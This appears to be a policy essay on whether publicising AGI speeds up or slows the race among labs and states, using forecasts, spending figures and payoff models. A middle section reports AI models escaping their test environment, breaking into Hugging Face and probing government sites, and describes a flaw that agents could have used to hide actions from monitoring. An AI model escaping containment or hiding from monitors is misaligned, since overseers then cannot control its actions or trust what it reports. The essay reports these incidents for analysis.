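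Whether a lag like Europe's is too long depends on whose forecast is right. A law proposed now would apply from mid-2033 if it took as long as Europe's high-risk rules. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's then-current forecast implied a 63% chance of transformative AI by January 2033. If that forecast is right, the law would probably come too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, however, put the chance of AGI by 2039 at only about 20%, after accounting for the possibility that it doesn't arrive this century. If they are right, the law would very likely come in time.

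### How long racers take

An existing lab can respond to news about AGI almost immediately because it already has chips, staff and customers. If it becomes more worried about a rival, it can shorten its testing next month.

New companies take longer. About eight years passed between Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which helped inspire OpenAI, and the release of ChatGPT. That is slightly longer than the AI Act's slowest rules need to take effect. A newcomer today probably needs less time, since it can copy known methods, rent computing power and hire experienced people.

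States without their own advanced chips face the longest delay. Ord suggests that American restrictions on chip sales to China may backfire if AGI arrives in 2035, because China will have had a strong reason and thirteen years to build its own chip industry. He says the White House considered this danger when it drafted the restrictions, but focused on shorter timelines.

A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of delay interact. Suppose that publicity today leads to new rules after four years, a new company able to compete after three, and a new state programme with its own chips after ten. Only the first figure has much basis in evidence, and the other two are illustrative. The table shows how many years each would be active before AGI.

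| AGI arrives in | New rules | New company | New state programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 years | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 years | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 years | 16 | 17 | 10 |

Publicity looks worst here when AGI is four years away, because a new rival has time to emerge but rules don't have time to take effect. If rules took three years and a new company took four, the same timeline would favour publicity. At eight years, the rules have had time to work but the new state programme hasn't. At twenty years, every response has arrived, so the effect of publicity depends on how strong each response is and how long it lasts.

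So publicity doesn't simply become more helpful or more harmful as AGI gets closer. Its effect also depends on how existing labs respond, which the table doesn't cover. Publicity two years before AGI can't speed labs up much if they are already racing as hard as they can, but if they aren't, two years is plenty of time for them to become more reckless.

### If AGI is near

When AGI is close, few newcomers have time to affect the outcome. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, considers a world in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027. They think one of today's leading American labs would very likely get there first. A defence ministry that became interested in late 2026 could perhaps fund that lab or take it over, but couldn't build a competitor.

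There may also be no later chance to warn anyone. Ord thinks the uncertainty about timelines is unlikely to clear up until AGI is almost here, when only crude responses will be possible. Waiting for better evidence would therefore leave only those responses.

Raising concern sooner also matters more when little time is left. A campaign that makes people concerned six months sooner gains a quarter of the remaining time if AGI is two years away, but less than 3% if it is twenty years away.

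If AGI is near, ordinary legislation might not be ready in time. That would leave measures officials can take under existing powers, emergency laws, and voluntary commitments by the labs. A few officials and executives could agree to most of these, and a mass campaign is an indirect way of reaching them. Forethought points out that people who work on AI safety currently have close ties to the leading labs, and expects their influence there to decline over time. This makes private persuasion a stronger alternative to publicity on short timelines than on long ones, at least for people with those ties.

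Publicity about a short timeline could also cause panic. In Han and colleagues' model, developers who expect a short race care much more about speed than those who expect a long one. Even without building a new chip industry, a government that thought AGI was two years away might pour money into the leading lab, rush permits for power stations and treat safety testing as optional.

Haste may also concentrate power. Assuming the United States comes to dominate AI, Taylor estimates the risk of a coup there at 22% if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 10% if it takes until 2035 and 7% if it takes until 2045. These numbers are guesses, but it is plausible that the risk is higher when automation comes sooner, since courts and legislatures would have less time to establish checks on whoever controls the technology. A frightened government that takes over the leading lab might make it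 more careful about safety but also increase the risk of a coup.

So far, there is little sign of the crash programme that people worry about most. *AI 2027* predicted that in mid-2026 China would merge its AI projects into a national effort and prioritise acquiring computing power. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that this didn't seem to have happened. They aren't experts on China and might have missed a secret programme, so this is only weak evidence that warnings of imminent AGI don't cause panic.

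### If AGI is far off

A campaign that starts early has time to grow. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered which kinds of work are worth doing decades before a danger arrives. Work on a specific problem is usually better done later, because people are "nearsighted" about the future and may prepare for the wrong thing. He thought specific research done decades early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later.

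Other kinds of work benefit from an early start. Changing direction is more useful before people have gone far the wrong way, and training is useful for longer if it comes first. Some projects have stages that must be done one after another. Above all, supporters recruit more supporters, so Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement early could yield a hundred hours of work later. But he warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

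For publicity, this suggests that early campaigns should build general concern and expertise, and leave demands for detailed rules until later. The AI Act illustrates the danger of writing detailed rules too early. The Commission proposed it nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, so the first draft was written for a rather different AI industry.

But much of the early period Ord had in mind has passed. In 2014 he was working from an expert survey with a median date of 2040 for human-level AI, and he recommended building capacity over the following decade. That decade ended in 2024, and his own median is now twelve years away. He still thinks that people who work on AI risk undervalue slow projects. Since he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, a project that needs five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its value. The same applies to a campaign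 that needs five years to produce a law, although someone who shares Kokotajlo's forecast would have to discount it far more.

Forethought expects that if AGI takes longer, the final stages of development will probably also go more slowly, which would give governments more warning. But governments would also have had more years to notice the dangers on their own, so campaigning today could add less unless its effects grow over time.

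Rivals also have more time to grow if AGI is far off. MacAskill puts the chance that the United States reaches AGI before China at 95% if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 80% if in 2035 and 50% if in 2045. Much of this shift might happen without any publicity, but a Chinese official who hears about AGI in 2026 can do far more in response by 2045 than by 2028.

Attention may not last that long. People get used to a danger that hasn't arrived, and legislators move on to other things. Concern also earns no money, whereas a chip factory or a popular AI product earns money that its owners can spend on making more. If publicity creates both concern and commercial activity, the commercial activity is more likely to survive once the headlines stop. Campaigners can reduce this disadvantage by turning concern into something durable while they have it, such as a law or an agency with its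 own budget. Even that may not last. The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules less than two years after the Act came into force.

It is hard to tell whether attention to AI is fading, or how quickly. When Lifland and colleagues compared *AI 2027* with events, their biggest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. The survey they had chosen as a measure showed no increase. They still thought AI seemed much more salient than a year earlier, and wondered if they had picked the wrong measure.

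### The cost of being early

If AGI is far off, people who said it was near may lose the credibility they need for later warnings. Ord points out that experts who name a year usually mean an even chance of AGI by then, while the public takes the year as a deadline. If that year passes without AGI, people feel entitled to complain.

This has already started with *AI 2027*. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded to such headlines in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, saying they had never been able to predict a specific year with confidence. According to commenters on Ord's essay, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out, and Lifland's was 2031. One of the scenario's contributors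 said there that Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when they started writing, and that changing a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work.

In August, the group itself estimated that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. A forecast that misses by a year or two would be very good for a technology like this. But Ord expects many people to treat the forecast as a failure in 2027, and thinks the wider community could share the blame.

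A false alarm therefore does much less harm if AGI comes soon than if it takes decades, because people will have few later warnings to ignore. Someone who thinks both are possible can reduce this harm by stating a range. Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. Even this is too confident as a summary of expert opinion, since the Forecasting Research Institute's experts think it will probably take longer. A safer message is that AGI could arrive within a few years, that nobody knows when it will, and that the preparations also take years.

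### Which timeline gives an effort more leverage?

Some people think it makes sense to act as if AGI is near even if it probably isn't, because their efforts would matter most in that case. A commenter on Ord's essay argues for this on the grounds that short timelines are riskier, fewer people are preparing for them, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. The commenter also thinks that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AGI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AGI comes soon. That is probably true of research, but less true of public warnings, which can lose credibility if AGI doesn't arrive soon.

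MacAskill and Taylor reply that the value of reducing the risk of an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be without one. They therefore multiply the possible reduction in risk by the expected value of a future without a takeover. To estimate that value, each gives four probabilities, namely that the world avoids extreme concentration of power, avoids other catastrophes, puts people with good enough values in charge, and then avoids mistakes in working out and acting on those values. Taylor's figures for 2027 are 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 0.21. Her product for 2035 is 0.27. MacAskill's products are much lower, at 0.044 for 2027 and 0.068 for 2035.

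By these estimates, the future is worth 29% to 54% more if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 than in 2027. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case therefore does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well achieve the larger cut, and should concentrate on short timelines. It thinks funders should aim closer to 2035, because it takes time to spend large sums well.

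Public campaigning seems to have more in common with the funders' position, because it needs time to recruit people and turn their concern into policy. Forethought thinks that outreach to students and support for junior politicians are worth much less if AGI arrives in 2027. A briefing for a minister who can act this year is closer to the direct work that suits short timelines. But these estimates are too rough to settle much. MacAskill and Taylor call some of their numbers "illegible guesses" and say the ranking could easily have changed if they had made them on a different day.

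### When attention changes the date

Attention to AGI can also bring it closer. If the attention attracts investment, labs can buy more computing power and train better models sooner. Lifland and colleagues' model includes this link between computing power and progress, and Halstead says he now expects more investment than the model's inputs assume. None of these forecasts includes an estimate of how much of that investment results from warnings about AGI. The typical Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about fifty years to about five over a five-year period, according to Ord, but impressive products could explain both the shorter forecasts and the investment.

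Even a small shift in when AGI arrives matters if new rules would take effect only shortly before it. Suppose the rules take five years to introduce. If AGI is six years away, they would be in force for one year before it arrives, and publicity that brings AGI forward by six months would halve that. If AGI is twenty years away, the same shift would reduce the time from 15 years to 14.5. However, the shift might be larger on a long timeline, because early investment has longer to grow.

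Losing time before AGI isn't harmful on every view. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that superintelligent AI could reduce most other threats to humanity, such as engineered pandemics, so delaying it leaves people exposed to them for longer. On this argument, delay tends to reduce the total risk only if the danger from AI is high compared with all other threats combined. Most people who warn about AGI think it is, so in their view speeding up AGI is harmful.

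People can also use publicity to try to delay AGI. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a proposal from the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making labs more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. If AGI is near, a crude rule that delays it by a few years may be more useful than a careful rule that arrives too late, because the delay also gives a careful rule time to take effect. A delay until 2040 would leave time for a law as slow as the AI Act. But a Chinese chip industry that started in 2022 would also have eighteen years to catch up, so the delay would have to apply to China too, or the United States would have to accept losing some of its lead.

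## Are the leading labs and states already racing as hard as they can?

If every company and government able to build AGI is already doing all it can to get there first, another book or Senate hearing about AGI can't make any of them go faster. It can still worry voters, officials and researchers, so its remaining effects are mostly good. If the premise of this "saturation argument" is true, most of the case for keeping quiet about AGI disappears.

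People with very different politics hold versions of the premise that the leading labs and states are already racing as hard as they can. *AGI in sight*, a forum post from the months after ChatGPT came out, calls the contest the "worst game of chicken ever" and says it "has already started". In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made a similar claim about states, saying that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

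But although the labs were already racing when the forum post appeared, they could still speed up a great deal. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, according to *Our latest work*, a page from the AI research group Epoch AI. An investor with $10 billion could have paid for 23 years of computing at that rate. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion. So the saturation argument was weak in 2023, whatever its merits now.

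A lab can be racing at its limit in one respect and far from it in another. For example, it might borrow as much as banks will lend but still spend months testing each model.

### Money

The argument that the leading labs are already racing as hard as they can looks strongest for spending. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that five American companies together plan to spend as much as $828 billion this year on data centres, chips and other equipment. Four of the five had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they spent more on such investments than their businesses brought in.

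| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Negative |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | Negative |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Positive |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | Negative |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Up to $88 billion | Negative |

The first four companies account for up to $740 billion of this. The technology site Tom's Hardware put their combined spending in 2025 at about $410 billion, so their spending is rising by up to about 80% in a year. In July, the same site's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) put the total spent by then at over $1 trillion.

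The companies have promised far more for later years. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's figures, lists more than $3 trillion in commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The total includes some spending that isn't for AI, such as consumer gadgets at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon. Still, this spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in the world, into negative free cash flow.

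A company in that position has to borrow or sell shares to spend more, and lenders have become warier. *Banks are pulling back* (Mills, 2026) reports that Wall Street seems to be reaching its limit on AI. The newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June but only $23 billion in September.

Even so, the race could intensify somewhat. Microsoft can still fund its investments from its own income, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027. More importantly, the limit on borrowing depends partly on lenders' beliefs. They are pulling back because they doubt the spending will pay off soon enough, and they would lend more if publicity convinced them that AGI was close and would be enormously profitable.

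Publicity could then raise both the prize and the spending limit, whereas the earlier example assumed that the rivals' limit was fixed. If publicity restored even a tenth of the borrowing lost between June and September, it would add $9 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic spends on computing in a quarter. That figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how lenders respond to talk of AGI. Publicity about the dangers could also make them more reluctant to lend, because a company that might have to halt its training runs is a riskier borrower.

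### Chips and power

Even a company with unlimited money would struggle to buy enough chips. An advanced AI chip needs a processor, several stacks of very fast memory and a packaging process that joins them. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of the world's advanced processor production. Memory and packaging were therefore the main bottlenecks.

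The memory shortage should last through 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip components explorer*, and all three big suppliers have effectively sold out. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the leading supplier, SK Hynix, had reportedly sold its whole production for 2026. A chief executive who comes to think AGI matters more than she had thought can outbid her rivals for memory, but she can't increase the total supply this year.

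A motivated buyer can still increase the supply of chips, though only after a delay of perhaps a few years. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, and even for the lithography machines used in them. The shortage is therefore a hard limit only if AGI arrives before the new supply does.

The AI industry still had room to speed up in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that the new AI computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, even though the industry now has far more money and plenty of excitement. The slower growth fits the idea that supply now limits the pace more than motivation does, but it doesn't prove it, because a larger industry would find sixfold growth harder to sustain anyway.

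A single lab can also speed up when the industry as a whole cannot, because the leading labs use only part of the world's AI computing power, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. At those rates, a hypothetical lab with a tenth of the world's computing power would increase its share by a third every year and take eight years to absorb all of it. Any lab with a small share can speed up for years by taking chips from other users, and more eager investors would help it do so.

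Electricity is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's total power demand at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's. Parekh cites a *Financial Times* report that blames project delays, a public backlash and nervous investors for slowing construction. Publicity could clearly slow the race here, because a town whose residents dislike data centres can refuse one, even if they know nothing about AGI.

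### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The next month, OpenAI found that its upcoming model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to meet the company's "critical" threshold, and it slowed down in response.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The company acknowledges that tighter security has caused "great cost and delays" in its research.

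In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, which KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes as the company's second pause in three months. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

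These pauses are a problem for the saturation argument. A lab that stops training for two weeks could have kept going, so it wasn't racing as hard as it could. Its main rival didn't stop with it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said days earlier it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report.

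The pauses were also fairly small. Axios pointed out in August that neither company was actually stopping, and OpenAI released Astra about two weeks later. The gap between open and closed models helps to explain why OpenAI could pause without falling behind. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Two weeks is less than a tenth of that gap. In mid-September, Astra also had the highest score on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, at 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

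So a leading lab could pause briefly without obviously losing its place. That doesn't show it could pause for six months. The full setback from the August pause may only show up in later models, since Astra's development was already well advanced. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab was ready to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He evidently thinks the labs are still close to full speed most of the time.

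The immediate causes of OpenAI's pause were its own models' behaviour and what it learned about Astra, rather than a public campaign. But Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior people who worked on safety or ethics had already left. In September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused both companies of racing straight to self-improving superintelligence.

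Public concern about AGI can slow a lab without any new law if the lab needs scarce researchers who refuse to work somewhere they consider reckless. It can also backfire if the more cautious researchers leave, which would make a future pause less likely.

### Safeguards and secrecy

A lab short of money and chips can still go faster by giving up precautions. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. Without it, OpenAI could run about 20% more of that work on the same chips, which equals about seven weeks of growth at its recent rate of fourfold a year. That gain is modest, but a company that feared losing by a month might drop the monitoring to get it. Skipping the next pause would also save time.

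OpenAI has said that its caution depends on its rivals. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) describes an April 2025 change to the company's safety policy, under which OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to keep its protections stronger than the rival's. This policy resembles the behavior of the copycat developers in Han and colleagues' model. Among such developers, a false report that one lab has become careless could lead the others to become careless too.

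OpenAI began rewriting that policy in August 2026, so the clause may not survive, but the temptation behind it would remain. Publicity that portrays every lab as reckless could make each of them less willing to hold back, even if it is meant to shame them. Criticising a lab for a specific failure is safer, because it doesn't suggest to its rivals that nobody else is being careful.

The labs could also become more secretive. Reuters reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal system and found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the groups hadn't verified this. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents.

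Much of this openness is voluntary, and a lab that came to see itself as part of a national-security project could end such reviews. Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, so a lab can make a race more dangerous by ending them, even when it can't put any more resources into the race.

### New entrants

Attention to AGI probably attracts fewer new labs than it used to, because competing now costs so much more. Anthropic is spending on computing at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, about ninety times its level in 2023. Only the largest companies and governments can match that, whereas a few founders with a good idea and wealthy backers could have matched the 2023 figure.

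Some large newcomers have managed to join the race. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and SpaceX, which now owns it, plans to spend up to $88 billion this year, though some of that will go to rockets and satellites. If open-weight models are only six or seven months behind the leading models at some tasks, a newcomer can also start from one and spend its money on improving it.

The chip shortage makes it harder for new labs to enter the race, but their entry can still do harm. Memory suppliers have already sold their supply, so a newcomer mostly gets chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else. The total amount of computing power hardly changes, but more labs share it, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that this alone can make a race more dangerous.

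Raising the salience of AGI in 2026 is unlikely to inspire a new frontier lab the way Bostrom's book inspired OpenAI. The newcomers to worry about are organisations, mostly governments, that already have enormous resources but haven't yet decided to pursue AGI.

### How hard Washington and Brussels are racing

The United States isn't racing as hard as its officials often suggest. Bessent said that if China were to pull ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". A government that took this literally would be spending most of its budget on AI, and the United States spends nowhere near that much.

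*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, describes a race for global dominance in AI. Its main measures are to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres and power, and help American companies sell AI abroad. It also includes research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and tests of leading models for national security risks. It doesn't set up a state project to build AGI.

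The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, sounds more like one. The order compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the comparison fits the mood better than the scale. The mission aims to speed up scientific discovery by connecting the Department of Energy's supercomputers and research data so that scientists can train specialised models on them. The order depended on Congress for money.

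The administration has resisted binding rules on AI, according to Axios, but it does run a voluntary review of new models. A government that believes AGI is important might make that review compulsory, reasoning that a model which hacks its way out of a lab threatens national security. But if it were determined to win above all else, it would presumably drop the review.

Europe has far more room to race harder. In 2025 the European Commission set out a plan to raise about €20 billion for up to five AI "gigafactories", large data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. That is less than a quarter of what Meta plans to spend in 2026. The EU describes the programme as a way to give European companies and researchers computing power and to depend less on America, which is a different goal from building AGI first.

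The case for a national sprint to AGI is still under debate. *Against racing to AGI*, a draft by Leonard Dung and a co-author, disputes the view that powerful nations should, for their own good, race to build AGI first. The paper says this view has recently become common, but argues that it underestimates the risks, overestimates what the winner would gain and neglects the alternatives to racing. If the view spread recently, it can presumably spread further. Careless publicity could still convert officials who haven't adopted it, and a good argument against racing could still reach them.

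### Does China's leadership want AGI?

Bessent's argument depends on what China is doing, and observers disagree about that. Some believe China's leaders are trying to build AGI before the United States does. Others think they mainly want Chinese factories, hospitals and offices to use AI widely, and that they regard AGI as a distant or secondary aim.

Official documents support the second reading well. In August 2025 China's State Council published guidelines for "AI Plus", a policy of spreading AI through industry, science, consumer products and public services. The main targets are more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government can meet targets like these with cheap models that work well enough. In April 2025 Xi Jinping had also told the Politburo that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

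There is also evidence that China is pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators render as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". A month later, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote it. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes AGI as his company's goal. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a 2025 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that China is pursuing general AI by several routes, so anyone who looks only for giant language models would miss much of the effort.

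A congressional commission, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, took a more alarming view of China in November 2024, when it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. That was surprising given the public evidence, which fits a Chinese state that promotes the use of AI everywhere and lets its companies aim for AGI if they wish. China could have a secret programme, but a large one would need a great many chips, which China is short of. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's largest.

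Chinese companies want more chips than they can legally buy. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. In the short run, these companies may well be racing as hard as they can, since more enthusiasm won't get them many more chips. The state could still race harder by taking chips from other users and giving them to one lab, or by cutting back its plans for wider AI use to concentrate on the frontier.

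If China's leaders already want AGI above all, more publicity about it changes little, and news of its dangers might do some good. If they mainly want useful AI, a very powerful state has not yet joined the race in earnest, and persuading its leaders that AGI will decide the balance of power might be the most harmful thing publicity could do. Chinese officials can read American speeches about a race that China can't be allowed to win, even though those speeches are aimed at American voters and legislators.

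This uncertainty is a reason for some caution in describing China. A campaigner can explain why nobody knows how to control a superhuman AI without claiming that China is about to build one. That claim may be false, it gives American officials a reason to hurry, and it could make China more likely to build such a system.

### What governments could still do

The AI boom is already huge by the standards of private investment. Parekh puts it at 3.6% of American output, compared with a peak of 2.2% for the railways. But it is modest compared with wartime spending. The United States devoted more than a third of its output to defence at the height of the Second World War.

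Money on that scale couldn't buy chips that don't exist, but a government could redirect existing chips to a lab. If a lab had 10% of the world's AI computing power and its government ordered cloud companies to hand over another 30%, the lab would have four times as much as before, roughly the increase that took OpenAI a year. *America's AI Action Plan* includes a mild version of this idea, in which the Pentagon arranges priority access to cloud computing for use in a national emergency.

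A government could also nationalise a lab or merge several, which might make the race safer by reducing the number of racers. But the labs Gan considered, which became safer when there were fewer of them, were competing for a commercial prize. If states take over, each may see the other's success as a threat to its survival, and that enmity would raise the risk again.

Militarisation might also make it harder for staff to speak out. A researcher can now resign from a company and explain why in public, as Coxon did. Someone with a security clearance would risk prosecution for revealing details. A defence ministry might secure its models more carefully than a start-up, since it has long experience with dangerous secrets. But it would have less reason to tell outsiders when a model had escaped, and it would be used to accepting risks to stay ahead.

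All of these steps depend on a few officials coming to believe that AGI is near and decisive. So even if Google and OpenAI are already racing as hard as they can, that is little evidence about how publicity would affect governments.

### When the racers have too much to lose

The saturation argument also assumes that publicity can help slow the race even if it can't speed it up. But slowing a race may be harder once it has run at full speed for a while. Meta has commitments of more than $800 billion, nearly half of them for data-centre leases that haven't started yet, and some of the payments stretch over 30 years. A lab that paused for a year would still owe rent on its leases. Investors also expect the leading labs to sell shares to the public, and a long pause just before a sale would be expensive.

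The costs also fall on people who have no interest in AI. A few technology companies make up a large part of the American stock market. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Fortune that if those companies sneeze, "the rest of the market would catch pneumonia". A legislator who votes to limit AI training may therefore have to answer to constituents whose pensions shrank.

The companies can also defend their interests directly. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, accuses technology firms of paying lobbyists to oppose what the firms support in public. He cites OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits, at a time when its leaders were warning about loss of control. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require.

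This suggests that a warning is more useful before the money is spent. A proposal to limit the size of training runs would have threatened hardly anyone's income in 2015, but now it threatens some of the largest companies in the world. Late publicity may do less harm, because fewer people remain to be drawn into the race, but it also faces more opposition.

But a company that has stretched its finances to keep up with its rivals may have a reason to want every lab to slow down together. In Tullock's contest, if every rival halves its spending, each keeps the same chance of winning and saves half the money. Lenders who worry about overbuilding might also welcome a joint slowdown. Some people at the labs already ask for outside restraint, and the leading companies have signed a joint letter about "pacing" their work.

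None of the leading labs or states can safely cut back very far alone, at least if they believe their rivals would carry on. OpenAI's two pauses suggest that a lab can pause by itself for a few weeks. A halt of a year or more would require rivals to stop too, including some in another country.

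## How does the chance of an international agreement change the value of attention?

A government that becomes worried about AGI can regulate its own companies, but not those of a rival country. If it sees no chance of a deal with that country, its worry may only make it hurry to develop AGI. The same worry might persuade both sides to sign a deal if one is achievable, so the value of publicity depends partly on how tractable an agreement is.

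### Racing or holding back

Suppose two states each choose whether to race for AGI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets only 1, because they spend a lot and neither gains an edge. A state that races alone gets 5 and its rival gets 0. Any racing also creates a chance p of a disaster that costs each state 10, so both lose 10p on average. One state's expected payoffs are then:

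| One state's choice | No chance of disaster | 10% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races, rival holds back | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Holds back, rival holds back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races, rival races | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Holds back, rival races | 0 | −1 | −3 |

At 10%, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0, although they could have had 3 each.

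Above 20%, a lone racer expects less than 3, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. But a state that expects its rival to race should still race, since −2 is better than −3. The game is now a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable and the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other.

The greater the danger, the less a state needs to trust its rival before holding back. If the chance of disaster is p and the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it should hold back when q is above 1/(10p − 1). That threshold is 50% when the chance of disaster is 30%, and 25% when the chance is 50%. A convincing warning therefore makes restraint possible and also reduces the trust that restraint requires.

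But the warning may also make the prize look bigger. If a lone racer would get 8 instead of 5, restraint is stable only when p is above 50%. If a campaign persuades both governments that the danger is 30% rather than 10%, but also that the winner would get 8, the expected value of racing alone rises from 4 to 5. Mutual restraint is still worth 3, so the campaign has increased the temptation to race.

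### Fear has to be mutual

Now suppose that one government thinks the chance of disaster is 50% and the other thinks it is 10%. The less worried government races. The more worried one knows this and races too, because its payoff is −4 if it races and −5 if it doesn't. Persuading only one government therefore doesn't prevent the race.

Even persuading both governments may not be enough. If each privately puts the danger at 50% but thinks the other puts it at 10%, both still race. Each has to know that the other is worried. Public attention has an advantage over private briefings because a president who warns about AGI on television also tells the rival government that he or she is worried. A joint scientific panel could also show each government that the other is worried, with less noise.

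Each state also needs to see whether the other is complying. Suppose inspectors detect a secret racer with probability d, early enough for the other state to catch up, and the two then race as usual. With a 10% chance of disaster, restraint is stable if inspectors detect at least a quarter of cheats. Inspection also protects the honest state, which no longer loses everything if it has misjudged its rival. The next table shows how confident a state must be in its rival before it should hold back.

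| Chance of disaster | No inspection | Inspectors catch half of cheats | Inspectors catch nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No confidence is enough | 33% | 4% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| 30% | 50% | 14% | 2% |
| 50% | 25% | 9% | 1% |

So good inspection can partly make up for a lack of fear. A government that puts the danger at only 10% might still sign a deal if it can check that others comply. Campaigners may therefore do as much good by explaining to officials how inspection could work as by alarming them further. The weak point is the assumption that a state that keeps to the deal can catch up with one that cheats. If a secret project could build an unbeatable lead in a few weeks, inspectors would have to find it very quickly.

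### Which dilemma is it?

Grace argued in 2022 that people who fear a world-conquering machine shouldn't respond only by trying to build a safer one first. They could also try to stop anyone from building one, at least while nobody knows how dangerous it would be. She thought much of this could happen without a treaty. Stopping without a treaty looks hopeless in the example above, because a state should always race if its rival does.

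That result assumes that two racers are no more likely to cause a disaster than one. Suppose instead that each racer independently has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, so that the chance with two racers is 51%. A state whose rival is racing would then gain 1 by joining and lose 2.1 from the extra danger, so it should hold back. When the risks are independent, holding back is better whatever the rival does, for any risk per racer between 20% and about 89%.

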